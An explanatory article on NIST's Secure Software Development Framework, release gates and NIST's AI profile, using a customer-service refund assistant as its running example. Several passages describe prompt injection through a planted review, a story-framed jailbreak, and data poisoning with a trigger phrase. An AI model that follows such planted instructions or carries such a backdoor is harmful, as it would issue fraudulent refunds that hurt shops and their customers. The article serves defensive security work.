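# The NIST Secure Software Development Framework and AI security gates in the development life cycle

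## Software development life cycles, release gates and what AI models change

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a set of practices for building software with fewer security vulnerabilities. NIST wrote it for all kinds of software and published a companion for AI models in July 2024. Organisations that build products on such models have to decide how to test them for security and which results should stop a release. They mostly make those decisions within routines that software teams established long before they shipped AI models.

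*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) defines a software development life cycle as a formal or informal methodology for designing, creating and maintaining software. The usual phases are requirements, design, implementation (writing the code), verification, release and support. A waterfall project goes through them once, in order, while an agile team repeats them in short cycles. Real projects mix the two. Microsoft's process in the early 2000s had five sequential milestones and looked like a waterfall, but *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) calls it a spiral because teams kept returning to requirements and design while they were writing code.

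### From a developer's machine to users

Combining the work of many programmers used to be a separate, miserable phase of software development. In his online essay *Continuous Integration* (2024), the programmer Martin Fowler recalls a summer internship at an English electronics company. A large team had finished programming after a couple of years and had then spent several months combining the pieces, and nobody really knew how much longer it would take.

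Kent Beck developed continuous integration in the 1990s to solve this problem. Everyone on the team merges their changes at least once a day into the mainline, the single shared copy of the code that will become the next version of the product. After every merge, an automated build turns the source code into a running program and checks it with a large suite of tests.

Fowler describes making one small change. He copies the mainline to his machine and builds it to check that it works before he changes anything. After an hour or so he has written the new feature and its tests. He fetches whatever his colleagues have merged since then and builds again, and this time a test fails. A colleague had moved some logic out of a function and corrected every use of it in the mainline, but could not have corrected a use that existed only on Fowler's machine. Fowler corrects it, the build passes, and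 he pushes the change to the mainline. A separate server then builds it again, in case it passed only because of something specific to his machine. Fowler counts a build as failed if even one test fails.

Continuous delivery covers the remaining steps to release. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) lists the stages as build, test, package and deploy, and engineers call the whole sequence a pipeline. Teams try to build the package once and use it in every later stage, so that they deploy exactly what they tested. They aim to keep the latest build always fit to release, which makes the timing of a release a business decision. Some teams go further and use continuous deployment, in which every change that passes all the automated tests goes to users without a person's approval, so the tests are the last chance to catch a mistake before it reaches users.

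### Gates

A gate is a point in development that a change or a release may pass only if it meets stated criteria, or if someone records an exception. Suppose a software firm sells a customer-service assistant to shops. The assistant is a chat window that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. One of the firm's developers adds a free library for reading PDF receipts, and that version has a previously reported vulnerability.

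GitHub, a site where teams store and review code, can check each pull request (a proposal to merge a change) for newly added libraries and raise an error if any of them has a known vulnerability. If the team has marked the check as required, the developer cannot merge the change until it passes. The team can also set how severe a vulnerability must be to fail the check, since GitHub warns that blocking low-risk ones may be too restrictive. The developer can usually resolve the error by moving to a version of the library in which its maintainers have fixed the vulnerability, then running the check again.

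This gate checks whether the library version is on a list of versions with known vulnerabilities. Repeating the check gives the same result unless someone has updated the list. The check cannot catch a vulnerability that nobody has reported, but the team knows that a pass means the version was not on the list when the check ran.

Other gates need a person. NIST recommends that a second developer review each change before it enters the mainline, and that developers who can approve merges should not be able to approve their own. Fowler has reservations about reviewing every change this way, because finding a reviewer and waiting for comments can stretch a job of minutes into hours or days. He traces the practice to open-source projects, where near-strangers submit code, and for a close-knit team he would keep blocking reviews for the cases that need them. People look for ways around gates that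 take too much time or patience. NIST acknowledges a similar problem with automated scanners, which can produce so many false alarms that developers stop paying attention to them.

### Where security steps in each phase came from

Most tests in a build check that a program does what its developers intended, while attackers look for behavior the developers didn't intend. Souppaya and colleagues count coding bugs, weak configuration settings, mistaken assumptions about whom or what to trust, and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities. Few life cycles address any of these in detail, so teams have to add the security work themselves.

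Malicious software spread along with home computers and the internet, and in January 2002 Microsoft launched an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. Product teams held "security pushes", periods of concentrated code review and security testing late in a project. Microsoft then spread that work across the whole development process as the Security Development Lifecycle, which Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* as launching in July 2004.

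Each phase acquired a security task. At the requirements stage, a central security team assigned the product team an adviser, known at Microsoft as the "security buddy". During design, the product team modelled threats by listing, for each component, what was worth protecting, how an attacker could reach it and how likely harm was. During coding, programmers used tools to scan source code for risky patterns and to fuzz the program, which means feeding it malformed input to see whether it breaks. When the software was functionally complete, the security push covered old code as well as new. A Final Security Review followed, two to six months before completion. The central team carried it out so that the product's developers were not judging their own work.

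According to Lipner and Howard, the review was meant to show top management how well the software would stand up to attack, as well as whether it passed. For major releases it included penetration testing, in which people try to break into the product, but they write that such testing "is not the way to achieve security". If the testers found a lot, the earlier phases had gone wrong, and the right response was to return to those phases, because fixing only the holes that the testers happened to find would leave the others in place.

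The results were encouraging, though Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to claim proof. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of the process, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had in its first year. The web server component of Windows Server 2003 had one bulletin in two years. Comparing a new product with an old one cannot isolate the effect of the process, and bulletins cover only the flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced.

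Over the next fifteen years, other organisations published plenty of similar guidance. Dodson, Souppaya and Scarfone (2020) state in *Mitigating the Risk of Software Vulnerabilities*, NIST's first version of the SSDF, that they introduce no new practices. They selected high-level ones and mapped them to 18 existing documents, including Microsoft's lifecycle. This provided a common vocabulary, so a team could add the practices to its existing life cycle and a customer could use the same terms to ask a supplier what it did. Lipner, by then executive director of the industry group SAFECode, wrote that his group and the trade association BSA had worked with NIST on the paper since planning began more than two years earlier.

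Dodson and colleagues also repeat an argument common throughout this literature, that the earlier in the life cycle a team deals with security, the less it generally pays for the same level of protection. Engineers call dealing with security earlier "shifting left" because diagrams of the life cycle usually run from left to right.

### What a model changes

The shop assistant still has a web page, a login and a database, which the library check protects as well as before, but it also contains a language model. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's AI companion to the SSDF, defines an AI model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. An AI system is any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. In this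 example, the system is the whole assistant: the model, the instructions the firm wrote for it, the connection to the order database and the tool that issues refunds.

Different organisations are often responsible for these parts. One company trains the model (the model producer), the software firm builds the assistant on it (the system producer), and the shop buys the assistant (the acquirer). This affects testing because the model producer can test how the model responds to hostile text, but cannot test a refund tool that another firm will connect to it a year later.

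A model's behaviour comes from its weights, numbers that the training process, rather than a programmer, adjusts until the outputs are acceptable. In an ordinary program, a rule against refunds after 30 days would be a line of code comparing two dates, which a reviewer could read and a test could check on days 30 and 31. If the firm leaves the rule to the model, no such line exists. If the assistant then promises a refund on day 45, a reviewer can read the firm's written instructions and the code that runs the model, but not the step where the model went wrong. Booth and colleagues make a similar distinction. Source code for a model's architecture suits ordinary engineering controls such as version tracking, but the final weights exist only after training, and developers struggle to track everything that went into them.

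A language model also takes in instructions and data through one channel. Programmers once had a similar problem with databases. A customer could type part of a database command into a form, and the database would run it. They fixed it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treated the text as a command. With a language model, the firm's instructions, the customer's question and any document the assistant looks up all arrive as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to put the firm's instructions first, but the model learns this priority only through training and sometimes fails to follow it. Booth and colleagues describe the general problem as a blurring of the boundary between a system's code and its data.

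Prompt injection is text in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker might post a product review that ends with a line telling any AI assistant to refund the reader's latest order to a certain account. When a customer asks what other buyers thought of the product, the assistant retrieves the review, and the line enters the model's input alongside the firm's own instructions.

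In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might ask for malicious code within a story about two hackers, and the assistant might write the code as dialogue. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap when a customer types hostile instructions directly into the chat. They still need different tests because a jailbreak usually causes harm through what the model writes, while a prompt injection often causes harm through what the system then does.

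Developers use AI red-teaming to find such failures before release. Booth and colleagues define it as organised testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with AI developers taking part. Testers would attack the shop assistant by planting instructions in fake reviews and trying the hackers' story and many variations on it, then record which attempts got a refund or a forbidden answer. The method resembles penetration testing, which Lipner and Howard wanted to keep to a limited role. But their advice assumed that code review and scanning tools had already removed most of the faults, and those methods can do little with a model's weights. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing by attack for a model than they did for Windows.

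Its results are also harder to interpret, because outputs vary between runs. A language model computes how probable each candidate for the next fragment of text is, and the software around it normally picks at random among the likely ones. The same planted review may do nothing in one run and produce a refund in another. If it works one time in fifty, a tester who tries it once will miss it 98% of the time. Fuzzing also involves chance, and Lipner and Howard noted that it is not guaranteed to find every bug. But an input that crashes a program under fuzzing will usually crash it again, so the programmer can repair the fault and confirm the repair. A model may fail only some of the time on the same input. It is then not obvious how to apply Fowler's rule that one failure turns the build red, because a team that runs enough attempts will nearly always see a failure.

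Faults in an AI model are also harder to repair. The developer with the faulty PDF library moved to a fixed version, but when a planted review leads to a refund, the firm has no line of code to correct. It can add a sentence to the assistant's instructions, but that may stop only that review and not the same trick in Portuguese. The model's producer can train the model further, which takes time and money that Booth and colleagues tell organisations to allow for. They recommend testing again after any retraining, because the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour and a change aimed at one fault can alter something else. They also recommend deciding in advance when to return to an earlier version of the model or stop using it.

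The firm can also leave the model as it is and use output validation, which means checking a model's output before another program, a tool or a person acts on it. When the assistant requests a refund, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the amount with the order price and the date with the 30-day limit, and refuse the request if either is wrong. Developers can read and test this code like any other. It would stop the refund on day 45, but it would allow a refund the customer never asked for if that refund met both rules, unless the firm added a check for that too.

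### Three views of where to enforce security

People who accept all of this still disagree about where in the life cycle to put the decisive check. Many organisations combine the three answers below.

One approach is for software teams to extend their existing checks to AI models, reviewing, scanning, testing and patching a model like any other software component.

Another approach is to add separate gates for AI, with their own tests, criteria and decision-makers, because some dangers come from what a model can do and have no counterpart in ordinary software.

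The last is to assume that some attacks on the model will always succeed, and to rely on output validation and limited permissions to contain the harm.

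## What the Secure Software Development Framework prescribes

The SSDF is NIST's account of what security checks should cover for software in general. A software team needs a clear account like this before extending its existing checks to AI models. Souppaya and colleagues published version 1.1 in February 2022, after a workshop for which NIST received more than 150 position papers. The core is a 15-page table, and most of the remaining text explains how to read it.

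### Groups, practices and tasks

The table has four groups. Prepare the Organization (PO) covers what a company sets up once and uses across projects, such as security requirements, staff roles, training, tools and well-protected computers for developers. Protect the Software (PS) covers preventing unauthorised changes to code, letting customers verify that a release is genuine, and storing old releases. Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) is the largest group and runs from design through coding and testing to default settings. Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers flaws found after release.

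Each group contains practices, and each practice has one to four tasks. A practice is an outcome with a short explanation of its benefits, and a task is an action that may be needed to achieve that outcome. PW.8, for example, is the practice of testing executable code (code in a form that a computer can run) to find vulnerabilities before release. Task PW.8.1 is to decide whether such testing is needed and which types to use. Task PW.8.2 is to design the tests, run them and record the results.

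The table gives "notional implementation examples" for each task, which are tools and methods that NIST suggests but does not require. PW.8.2 has nine, including fuzzing, penetration testing and adding tests for previously reported vulnerabilities. The last column lists references to matching passages in older guidance, such as Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, where readers can find more detail.

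Version 1.1 has 19 practices and 42 tasks. The numbering goes higher than these totals because NIST does not reuse a number after moving a practice or task. PW.3, for instance, is now only a note that its contents have moved. NIST's December 2025 draft of version 1.2 has two more practices.

| Group | Version 1.1: practices | Version 1.1: tasks | Draft 1.2: practices | Draft 1.2: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
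| Prepare the Organization (PO) | 5 | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 42 | 21 | 49 |

The table is not arranged by importance or by the order in which work should be done. Each team has to decide when to do each task in its own process.

### One vulnerability from requirement to root cause

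The firm that sells the shop assistant also gives customers an order lookup page that doesn't use a language model. If the software checks that a customer has logged in but not that the order belongs to her, she could open her own order, 1041, change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's name and address.

Under the SSDF, work on this risk starts before anyone writes the page. For PO.1, the firm writes down its security requirements, which might include a rule that only the customer concerned and authorised employees can read an order. The firm can then apply this rule to all its projects. NIST recommends reviewing the requirements at least once a year, and sooner after a serious vulnerability or incident. The firm should also tell the suppliers of any commercial components what it requires of them.

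PW.1 covers design, including threat modelling. The team classifies the data the page will handle, sees that it includes home addresses, and looks more closely at access control, which Souppaya and colleagues name as a high-risk area. It decides that the server will compare the customer's account with the owner of the order, and records that decision. For PW.2, someone who did not work on the design, or an automated process, checks that the design meets the requirement.

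PW.5 covers writing the code. Its first example is to validate all inputs, which would not help much here because 1042 is a valid order number. The programmer has to remember the ownership check. Suppose she includes it in the code for the web page but forgets it in the separate code for the firm's mobile app.

For PW.7, a person, a tool or both examine the source code. A tool that scans for risky patterns may well miss this flaw, because the program is missing a line and the lines it does have all look normal. A colleague working from a checklist that includes the ownership rule is more likely to catch it. The team records any findings in its tracking system, along with recommended fixes.

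For PW.8, the firm tests the running software. An automated test logs in as one customer and requests another customer's order. The web page passes, but nobody has written the same test for the app. Penetration testers might have noticed the flaw, but Souppaya and colleagues suggest them only for high-risk scenarios and only if resources are available. The firm used none, and it ships the release with the flaw in it.

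The firm archives that release, as PS.3 recommends. It keeps the files, the information needed to verify that nobody has altered them, and provenance data, which records where each component came from. Provenance data often takes the form of a software bill of materials, a list of everything in the release.

Four months later a customer reports the problem to the firm. RV.1 includes having a policy for such reports, making it easy for outsiders to send them, and investigating every credible one. The developers check the archive and find that the flaw has been in the app since its first version. For RV.2 they estimate how easily someone could exploit it and how much harm would follow. The firm must then either fix the flaw or handle the risk in another way, such as accepting it. It chooses to fix the flaw, switches off order lookup in the app until the fix is ready, and sends the shops an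 advisory that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions.

RV.3 is about why the flaw occurred. The developers find that programmers have been writing the ownership check by hand in each new piece of code, and this is the third time someone has left it out. They search the rest of the product for the same omission and move the check into one shared function. They also add a test of the app to the automated suite and a code scanner rule that flags any code that reads an order without calling that function. If another programmer forgets the check, the team should now find out before release.

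### PO.4 and the criteria for a gate

The flawed release passed all of the firm's checks because the firm did not require a test of the app before release. A firm sets such conditions under PO.4, "Define and Use Criteria for Software Security Checks". PO.4.1 covers defining the criteria and tracking them throughout the life cycle, and PO.4.2 covers collecting and protecting the information needed to tell whether the software meets them.

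Under the first example in PO.4.1, the criteria should adequately indicate how well the firm is managing security risk. A rule that all tests must pass would not do this if none of the tests dealt with security. Souppaya and colleagues suggest performance indicators, risk indicators and severity scores, which rate how serious a vulnerability is. For order lookup, the firm might require that no known vulnerability above a certain severity remains open, and that the test of whether one customer can read another's order passes on both the web page and the app.

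The firm can add these criteria to its existing checks. Agile teams keep a Definition of Done, a shared list of conditions that work must meet before it counts as finished. The list might already require a colleague's review and a passing build. If the team adds the ownership test, it will test each feature on completion, while the programmer still remembers the code, and not just before a release.

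In another example under PO.4.1, the firm logs approvals, rejections and exception requests in the system it uses to track the work. Suppose the ownership test fails two days before a big sale, and a manager wants to release anyway and fix the app the following week. The firm can later check the log to see who requested the exception and who approved it. NIST does not list what a log entry should contain. Under PO.1.2 and PW.1.2, it recommends periodically reviewing approved exceptions, which would catch the problem if the app was never fixed.

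The logs also help the firm judge its criteria. Souppaya and colleagues recommend analysing them alongside each project's security successes and failures. If most of the firm's serious flaws reached customers through exceptions, it is probably granting too many. If most were in releases that met every criterion, the criteria have a gap, as they did with the app.

Under PO.4.2, the firm's tools gather test results automatically, and only authorised people can see them. Nobody should be able to alter or delete the results, since a programmer could otherwise pass a check by editing its result. The firm can also set the pipeline to reject any release that fails a criterion. Souppaya and colleagues add that the firm should review automated decisions from time to time. This is sensible, because a rule that no longer suits the product will otherwise keep passing releases.

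A team that did all of this would have a gate, though the table for version 1.1 uses the word "gates" only once, in an example under PO.1.2 about verifying at key points that software meets its requirements. The table sets no pass mark. PW.5 mentions vulnerabilities above a certain severity, but each organisation defines that level for itself, as it must define "well-secured" and "qualified person". NIST leaves the question of authority nearly as open. One example under PO.2.3 is to make a single leader or leadership team accountable for releasing software, but neither task in PO.4 specifies who may grant an exception.

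### Outcomes instead of methods

Souppaya and colleagues deliberately describe what each practice should achieve and leave the tools and techniques to the software's producer. They also expect producers to skip practices that do not apply. For example, a team that uses no compiler can ignore the practice on configuring one. In less clear-cut cases, the team should weigh risk, cost, feasibility and how easily it could automate the work.

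NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, suggests that an organisation begin by comparing the outcomes it achieves now with the framework's practices, noting the gaps, and planning which to close first based on its business and the risks it is willing to take. NIST stresses on that page and in version 1.1 that it does not intend the SSDF as a checklist.

The main argument for this design is that it fits almost any process. A company with five long milestones and a team that releases every change the same day can both follow the practices. A small firm can carry them out informally, while a bank can document every step. NIST intends the practices for industrial control systems and internet-connected devices as well as office software. A company that already has good security routines should not have to replace them.

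More specific rules would also become outdated. If NIST had required every producer to fuzz its software once a week, some would have spent time fuzzing programs that take hardly any input, and the rule would have stayed in place until the next version. The draft of that version came nearly four years after version 1.1.

The drawback is that two firms can both claim to follow the SSDF while doing very different work. One might run a free scanning tool against its product the evening before each release and file the report. Another might fuzz its software every night, hire outside testers twice a year and turn each finding of theirs into an automated test. Both have chosen types of testing, carried them out and documented the results, which is what PW.8 involves. A third firm could do no such testing and still point to PW.8.1, because that task is to determine whether to test executable code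 at all. Similarly, a firm has defined criteria under PO.4 whether it blocks releases for moderate known vulnerabilities or only for the most severe.

Souppaya and colleagues expect the degree and formality of the work to vary between producers, though they also write that the practices are clear enough not to leave too much open to interpretation. The variation does little harm to a firm's own planning, since the firm knows what it has done, but it means that a customer learns very little from a supplier's statement that it follows the SSDF.

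The customer could learn more from the records a supplier keeps as it works. Under PO.3.3, a firm configures its tools to produce evidence of its security practices, such as logs of reviews and tests. In July, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, the industry group that Lipner directs, announced an updated guide that relies on such evidence, *Secure by Design v1.1* (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The guide is based on the SSDF and links its practices to the roles responsible for them and to development records that can show they were followed.

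An assessor would quickly notice the difference between the scanning firm's test records and the fuzzing firm's. She would still have to judge whether an evening of scanning was enough for that product, because the SSDF sets no threshold. The guide makes claims easier to check, but the announcement contains no data on whether firms that score well have fewer vulnerabilities.

Version 1.1 also contains no such data. Souppaya and colleagues write that following the practices should help reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, and they support each task with references to established guidance that recommends similar work. These references are evidence that experienced practitioners agree, which lends the practices some support, but they don't measure the practices' effect. Lipner and Howard had before-and-after figures for Windows Server, but those covered one company's process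 long before the SSDF existed.

The framework's flexibility also makes its effect hard to study. A researcher who asked firms whether they followed PW.8 would put the scanning firm and the fuzzing firm in the same group, which would make any benefit from the fuzzing harder to detect. Counting reported vulnerabilities is also a problem, because a firm that makes it easier for outsiders to report flaws, as RV.1 recommends, will probably hear about more of them and look worse just as its security is improving. A good study would have to record in some detail what each firm did and use an outcome that depends less on how hard the firm looks for flaws, such as how often attackers exploited a flaw before a fix was available.

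### The draft of version 1.2

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of the framework's first revision since 2022. It responds to a June 2025 executive order that called for more guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. The draft keeps all 19 practices and 42 tasks, rewords two of the tasks, and adds two practices.

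The first addition, PO.6, is a plan for continuous improvement. Its three tasks are to update development environments as threats change, to look for new tools and techniques that prevent errors, and to improve the handling of vulnerabilities. A firm might adopt a programming language, or a new feature of an existing one, that rules out a whole class of flaws. It might also revisit past decisions, especially decisions not to issue an update. If it dealt with a flaw by telling customers to change a setting, it would later ask them how that had worked.

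PS.4 covers reliable updates and is more relevant to gates. Its four tasks are to test releases, send them out in stages, reverse them when they fail and keep the delivery system dependable. In a staged release, a producer first gives the new version to a small group, sometimes called canaries, and waits before releasing it more widely. Customers can mark which of their systems are critical and which can safely take early updates. If an update fails, the software should return automatically to the last configuration that worked.

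The firm with the order flaw could use this practice to deliver its fix by sending the new app to customers of five shops, waiting a few days for complaints and then continuing with the rest. If the update breaks the checkout, the firm restores the previous version. That version still has the order flaw, so Booth and colleagues also recommend protection against unauthorised rollback to vulnerable versions. The firm would have to decide who can authorise a rollback, and whether a broken checkout is worse than exposed addresses.

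Staged release gives a producer another chance to stop a bad version after it has passed the tests. It works best for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as a crash on a certain type of phone. It works less well against security flaws, because five shops may use a new version for weeks without anyone attacking it. The order flaw, for example, went unnoticed for four months even though every shop was using the app.

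Task PS.4.1 in the draft is to test all releases thoroughly, following the guidance in the PW group. This seems to give firms less room to skip testing than version 1.1 does, although that guidance still includes PW.8.1, in which a firm decides whether to test. The draft doesn't set a pass mark either.

Most of the other changes are new examples. Several could have helped the order-lookup team or would help a team that builds on a language model:

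- Under PW.8.2, developers test failure paths, meaning what the software does when something goes wrong, and exercise the features that depend on other companies' components.
- Under PW.1.3, they give each part of the software only the privileges it needs.
- Under PW.5.1, they design interfaces around well-structured input that a program can easily validate. A form with a field for the order number meets this description, but a chat window that accepts any sentence does not.
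- Under PW.4.4, they check whether a library they use has changed owners, and consider what the change could mean for its security.
- Under PW.1.1, they consider sharing their threat models with customers under controlled conditions, so that customers can make their own decisions about risk.

NIST took comments on the December draft of version 1.2 until the end of January 2026 and planned to publish the final version by March 31. At the end of May, NIST's *Executive Order 14306* page still showed only the draft, so version 1.1 was still the latest final version. A customer naming a version in a contract should check whether NIST has since completed 1.2.

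None of the 32 entries in the draft's reference list is about AI. The list does not include NIST's own AI companion to the framework, which came out 17 months before the draft. The companion is a community profile, NIST's term for a version of the SSDF's practices and tasks with additions for a particular use. NIST wrote it to be read with version 1.1, so a team that builds or uses AI models needs both documents.

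## The case for treating an AI model as software: NIST's AI profile

NIST's AI profile, Special Publication 800-218A, is the main text for the view that the people, tools and records that protect a product's other components should also protect its AI model.

AI models share many risks with other software components. Suppose the firm behind the shop assistant downloads its language model from the internet. An attacker could have altered the file, and nobody at the firm may know who trained the model or on what data. If a customer complains in June about an answer she got in March, the firm may not be able to tell which version of the model gave it. The firm has already dealt with such problems in other components with digital signatures, a software bill of materials and an archive of releases. Booth and colleagues also start from the premise that AI models and systems share much of the risk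 of any other digital system.

The firm's existing process also has the power to stop a merge when a check fails, and it requires managers to log exceptions. A separate AI review would have to be given the same power, and developers would have to wait in a second queue. Many attacks also involve both the model and ordinary code. A planted review leads to a refund only if the assistant retrieves it, the model follows the instructions in it and the refund tool accepts the request. A team responsible for all three steps can stop the attack wherever that is easiest.

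*Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, who welcomed the profile because NIST was not reinventing what it means to be secure: "we're taking things that are proven and adapting them ..." The slides in BSA's *Cybersecurity for Generative AI* (2024) also start with existing software security frameworks, including the SSDF, and then list features of AI that may leave gaps, such as its dependence on data and its autonomy. BSA represents software companies, which would find it cheaper to extend a security programme than to build another. The practices that Jernite calls proven have a long record with ordinary software but a much shorter one with models.

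### How the profile works

The profile is a table like the one in SSDF version 1.1, with the same four groups of practices and tasks. Booth and colleagues add a priority for each task and, for most tasks, a few items specific to AI.

A High priority means that a task is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. A Medium task directly supports that security, and a Low task is useful but generally no more important than most others. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are High, 22 Medium and 5 Low. Booth and colleagues offer these ratings as a starting point for organisations to set their own, and do not explain how they arrived at them.

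Each AI-specific item is labelled R for a recommendation, which the organisation should carry out, C for a consideration, which it should only consider carrying out, or N for a note with further information. PW.8.2.R2, for example, is the second recommendation under task PW.8.2. Ten tasks have no AI-specific items, so for those a team follows version 1.1.

The profile has no implementation examples, although NIST was considering adding some later. Version 1.1 suggests fuzzing or penetration testing for programs, while the profile names red teaming as an option for models but doesn't describe how to do it.

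### New tasks for data, weights and monitoring

Six of the 48 tasks are not in version 1.1. Three of them make up a new practice, PW.3, on checking the data used to train and test a model. PW.3 is empty in version 1.1, so a supplier that claims to follow PW.3 should say which document it means.

Suppose the firm fine-tunes its model, which means training it further, on two years of customer chats. A fraudster has added several hundred fake chats to the collection, each containing an odd phrase followed by a refund. The model may learn to offer a refund to anyone who types the phrase. This attack is called data poisoning, and a reviewer who reads only the program's source code will not find it.

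Under PW.3.1, the firm would check the chats for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity (too little variety) before using them. Booth and colleagues suggest automated methods such as anomaly detection and filtering, and a person could also look through the data. Under PW.3.2, the firm would record where the data came from and which parts have no known origin, so that after an incident it would know which data to examine first. Under PW.3.3, it would include adversarial samples, meaning inputs designed to make the model fail, in both training and testing data. The firm should keep some samples for testing only, since a model may learn to resist the exact attacks it was trained on while remaining vulnerable to others.

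PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 cover protecting the data and the model's weights from unauthorised access and changes. An attacker who can edit the test data could remove the attacks that work so that the model passes. An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without the producer's filters, and one who alters them can change the model's behaviour without touching source code. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights separately from training data and adding protection in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, requiring more than one person to authorise access, and using computers with no network connection. Under the older task PS.1.1, they suggest considering whether to prevent all human access to the weights.

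PO.5.3 is continuous monitoring of the environments where developers build and train software. If someone starts copying a model's weights at three in the morning, the firm's tools should raise an alert. The monitoring does not cover the assistant's conversations with customers, which take place outside the development environment.

PW.3.2 and PW.3.3 have Medium priority, and the other four new tasks have High.

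Booth and colleagues also extend tasks already in version 1.1. Under PW.4.4, a firm should check the integrity, origin and security of any model it acquires, scan it for malicious content and test it thoroughly before use. The firm can do all of this with a model it has downloaded, but if the model runs on the producer's servers, the firm can test its answers but cannot scan the weights. It has to rely on the producer for the scan, and Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that states who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to having done its share.

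### The two gates

A firm could build two release gates from the profile, one on adversarial testing and one on output validation. Adversarial testing is part of PW.8, the practice of testing executable code. Under PW.8.1, Booth and colleagues recommend including AI models in the organisation's testing policies. They list six forms of testing that a team can use: unit, integration, penetration, use case and adversarial testing, and red teaming. Their glossary defines red teaming but not adversarial testing, so a reader has to guess how the two differ. Under PW.8.2, they recommend testing all AI models according to those policies, and testing again after retraining a model or adding data sources.

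Output validation is part of PW.5, on writing secure code. Under PW.5.1, developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs "within the context of the AI model", and sanitise or drop any that have issues. In the shop assistant, the code that checks each refund request could do this validation.

Developers should also encode inputs and outputs so that nothing in them runs as unauthorised code. For example, a customer might get the assistant to include a small program in its reply. If the firm's web page inserted the reply unchanged, a browser could run the program. Encoding replaces the characters that mark the start of a program with harmless ones, so the customer sees only text.

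Validation runs on every reply after the product has shipped. The firm makes it a release gate by refusing to release a version unless the validation code is in place and passes its own tests. It would write that condition under PO.4.1, the task of defining criteria for security checks. Booth and colleagues add a recommendation to that task to implement guardrails and other controls throughout the AI development life cycle, and they suggest considering human review and approval for checks "beyond risk-based thresholds". The firm might let automated tests approve a change to the assistant's greeting but require its head of security to approve a higher refund limit.

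| Task | Priority | AI-specific items | What the firm must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.4.1, define criteria | Medium | R1: guardrails and controls throughout development; C1: consider human approval above a risk threshold | The criteria, the threshold and who approves |
| PO.4.2, gather information for the criteria | Low | None | What to record and for how long |
| PW.5.1, write secure code | High | R2: log, analyse and validate inputs and outputs; R3: encode them | Which outputs have "issues" |
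| PW.8.1, choose types of testing | High | R1: include models in testing policies; C1: consider automated regression tests | Which types to use |
| PW.8.2, run the tests | High | R1: test all models; R2: retest after retraining or new data | Number of attempts, method and pass mark |
| RV.1.2, look for undetected vulnerabilities | Medium | R1: scan and test frequently; R2: rely mainly on automation; R3: periodic audits | How often |

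### Decisions that the profile leaves open

Booth and colleagues rate testing (PW.8.2) as High priority, setting the criteria (PO.4.1) as Medium, and collecting the information needed to apply those criteria as Low. A firm with little time might start with the High tasks and so have test results before it had decided which results should stop a release. It would probably then make that decision with a launch date approaching. A Medium rating does not make a task optional, and the priorities are not a schedule. But a test cannot work as a gate without a criterion, so firms that want a gate should give PO.4.1 the same priority as PW.8.2.

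The recommendations on testing also depend heavily on each firm's policy. Suppose a firm's policy is to test its shop assistant with ten planted hostile reviews, trying each once. If all ten attacks fail and the firm releases the product, it has tested for vulnerabilities in accordance with its policy, as Booth and colleagues recommend. But if each review had a one-in-fifty chance of producing a refund, all ten attempts would still fail about 82% of the time. The profile doesn't specify a minimum number of attempts, a method for choosing attacks or an acceptable success rate for attackers.

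NIST had good reason not to set one pass mark for every product. An assistant that recommends books can tolerate more failures than one that moves money, and NIST left similar decisions to producers throughout version 1.1. But it could still have recommended that firms report how many attempts they made.

Booth and colleagues name only retraining and new data sources as reasons to test again. But the firm could also change the assistant without altering the weights or the data, by rewriting its instructions, giving it a tool for changing delivery addresses or loosening a filter. Any of these changes could make the planted reviews more effective, and the new tool might also let an attacker redirect a parcel.

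Treating the model as a software component gives a fairly good answer to the question of which changes require testing, because continuous integration runs the tests after every change. Booth and colleagues suggest considering automated tests in the pipeline as part of regression testing, which means rerunning a stored set of tests after each change. If a firm keeps its AI assistant's instructions and filter settings in the same repository as its source code, changing a sentence in the instructions will trigger the tests just as changing a function does.

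This works only if the tests are practical to run that often and include attacks on the whole assistant. It also fails if the model's producer updates a hosted model without telling the firm, since nothing changes in the firm's own code. The frequent testing in RV.1.2 could catch that, though possibly after customers have used the new version.

### Limits and public objections

Booth and colleagues limit the profile to cybersecurity risk and tell organisations to use other guidance to manage other risks, such as bias and threats to privacy or intellectual property. In practice the risks overlap. Logging every input and output helps the firm investigate an attack, but it also creates a large store of customers' names, addresses and complaints. A team that read only the profile would learn to secure the logs, but not how long to keep them or whether to collect all of that text.

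The profile's title mentions dual-use foundation models, which the profile defines to include models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. But its tasks are about protecting models and finding vulnerabilities in them, so a firm could complete every task without measuring whether its model could help non-experts make such weapons.

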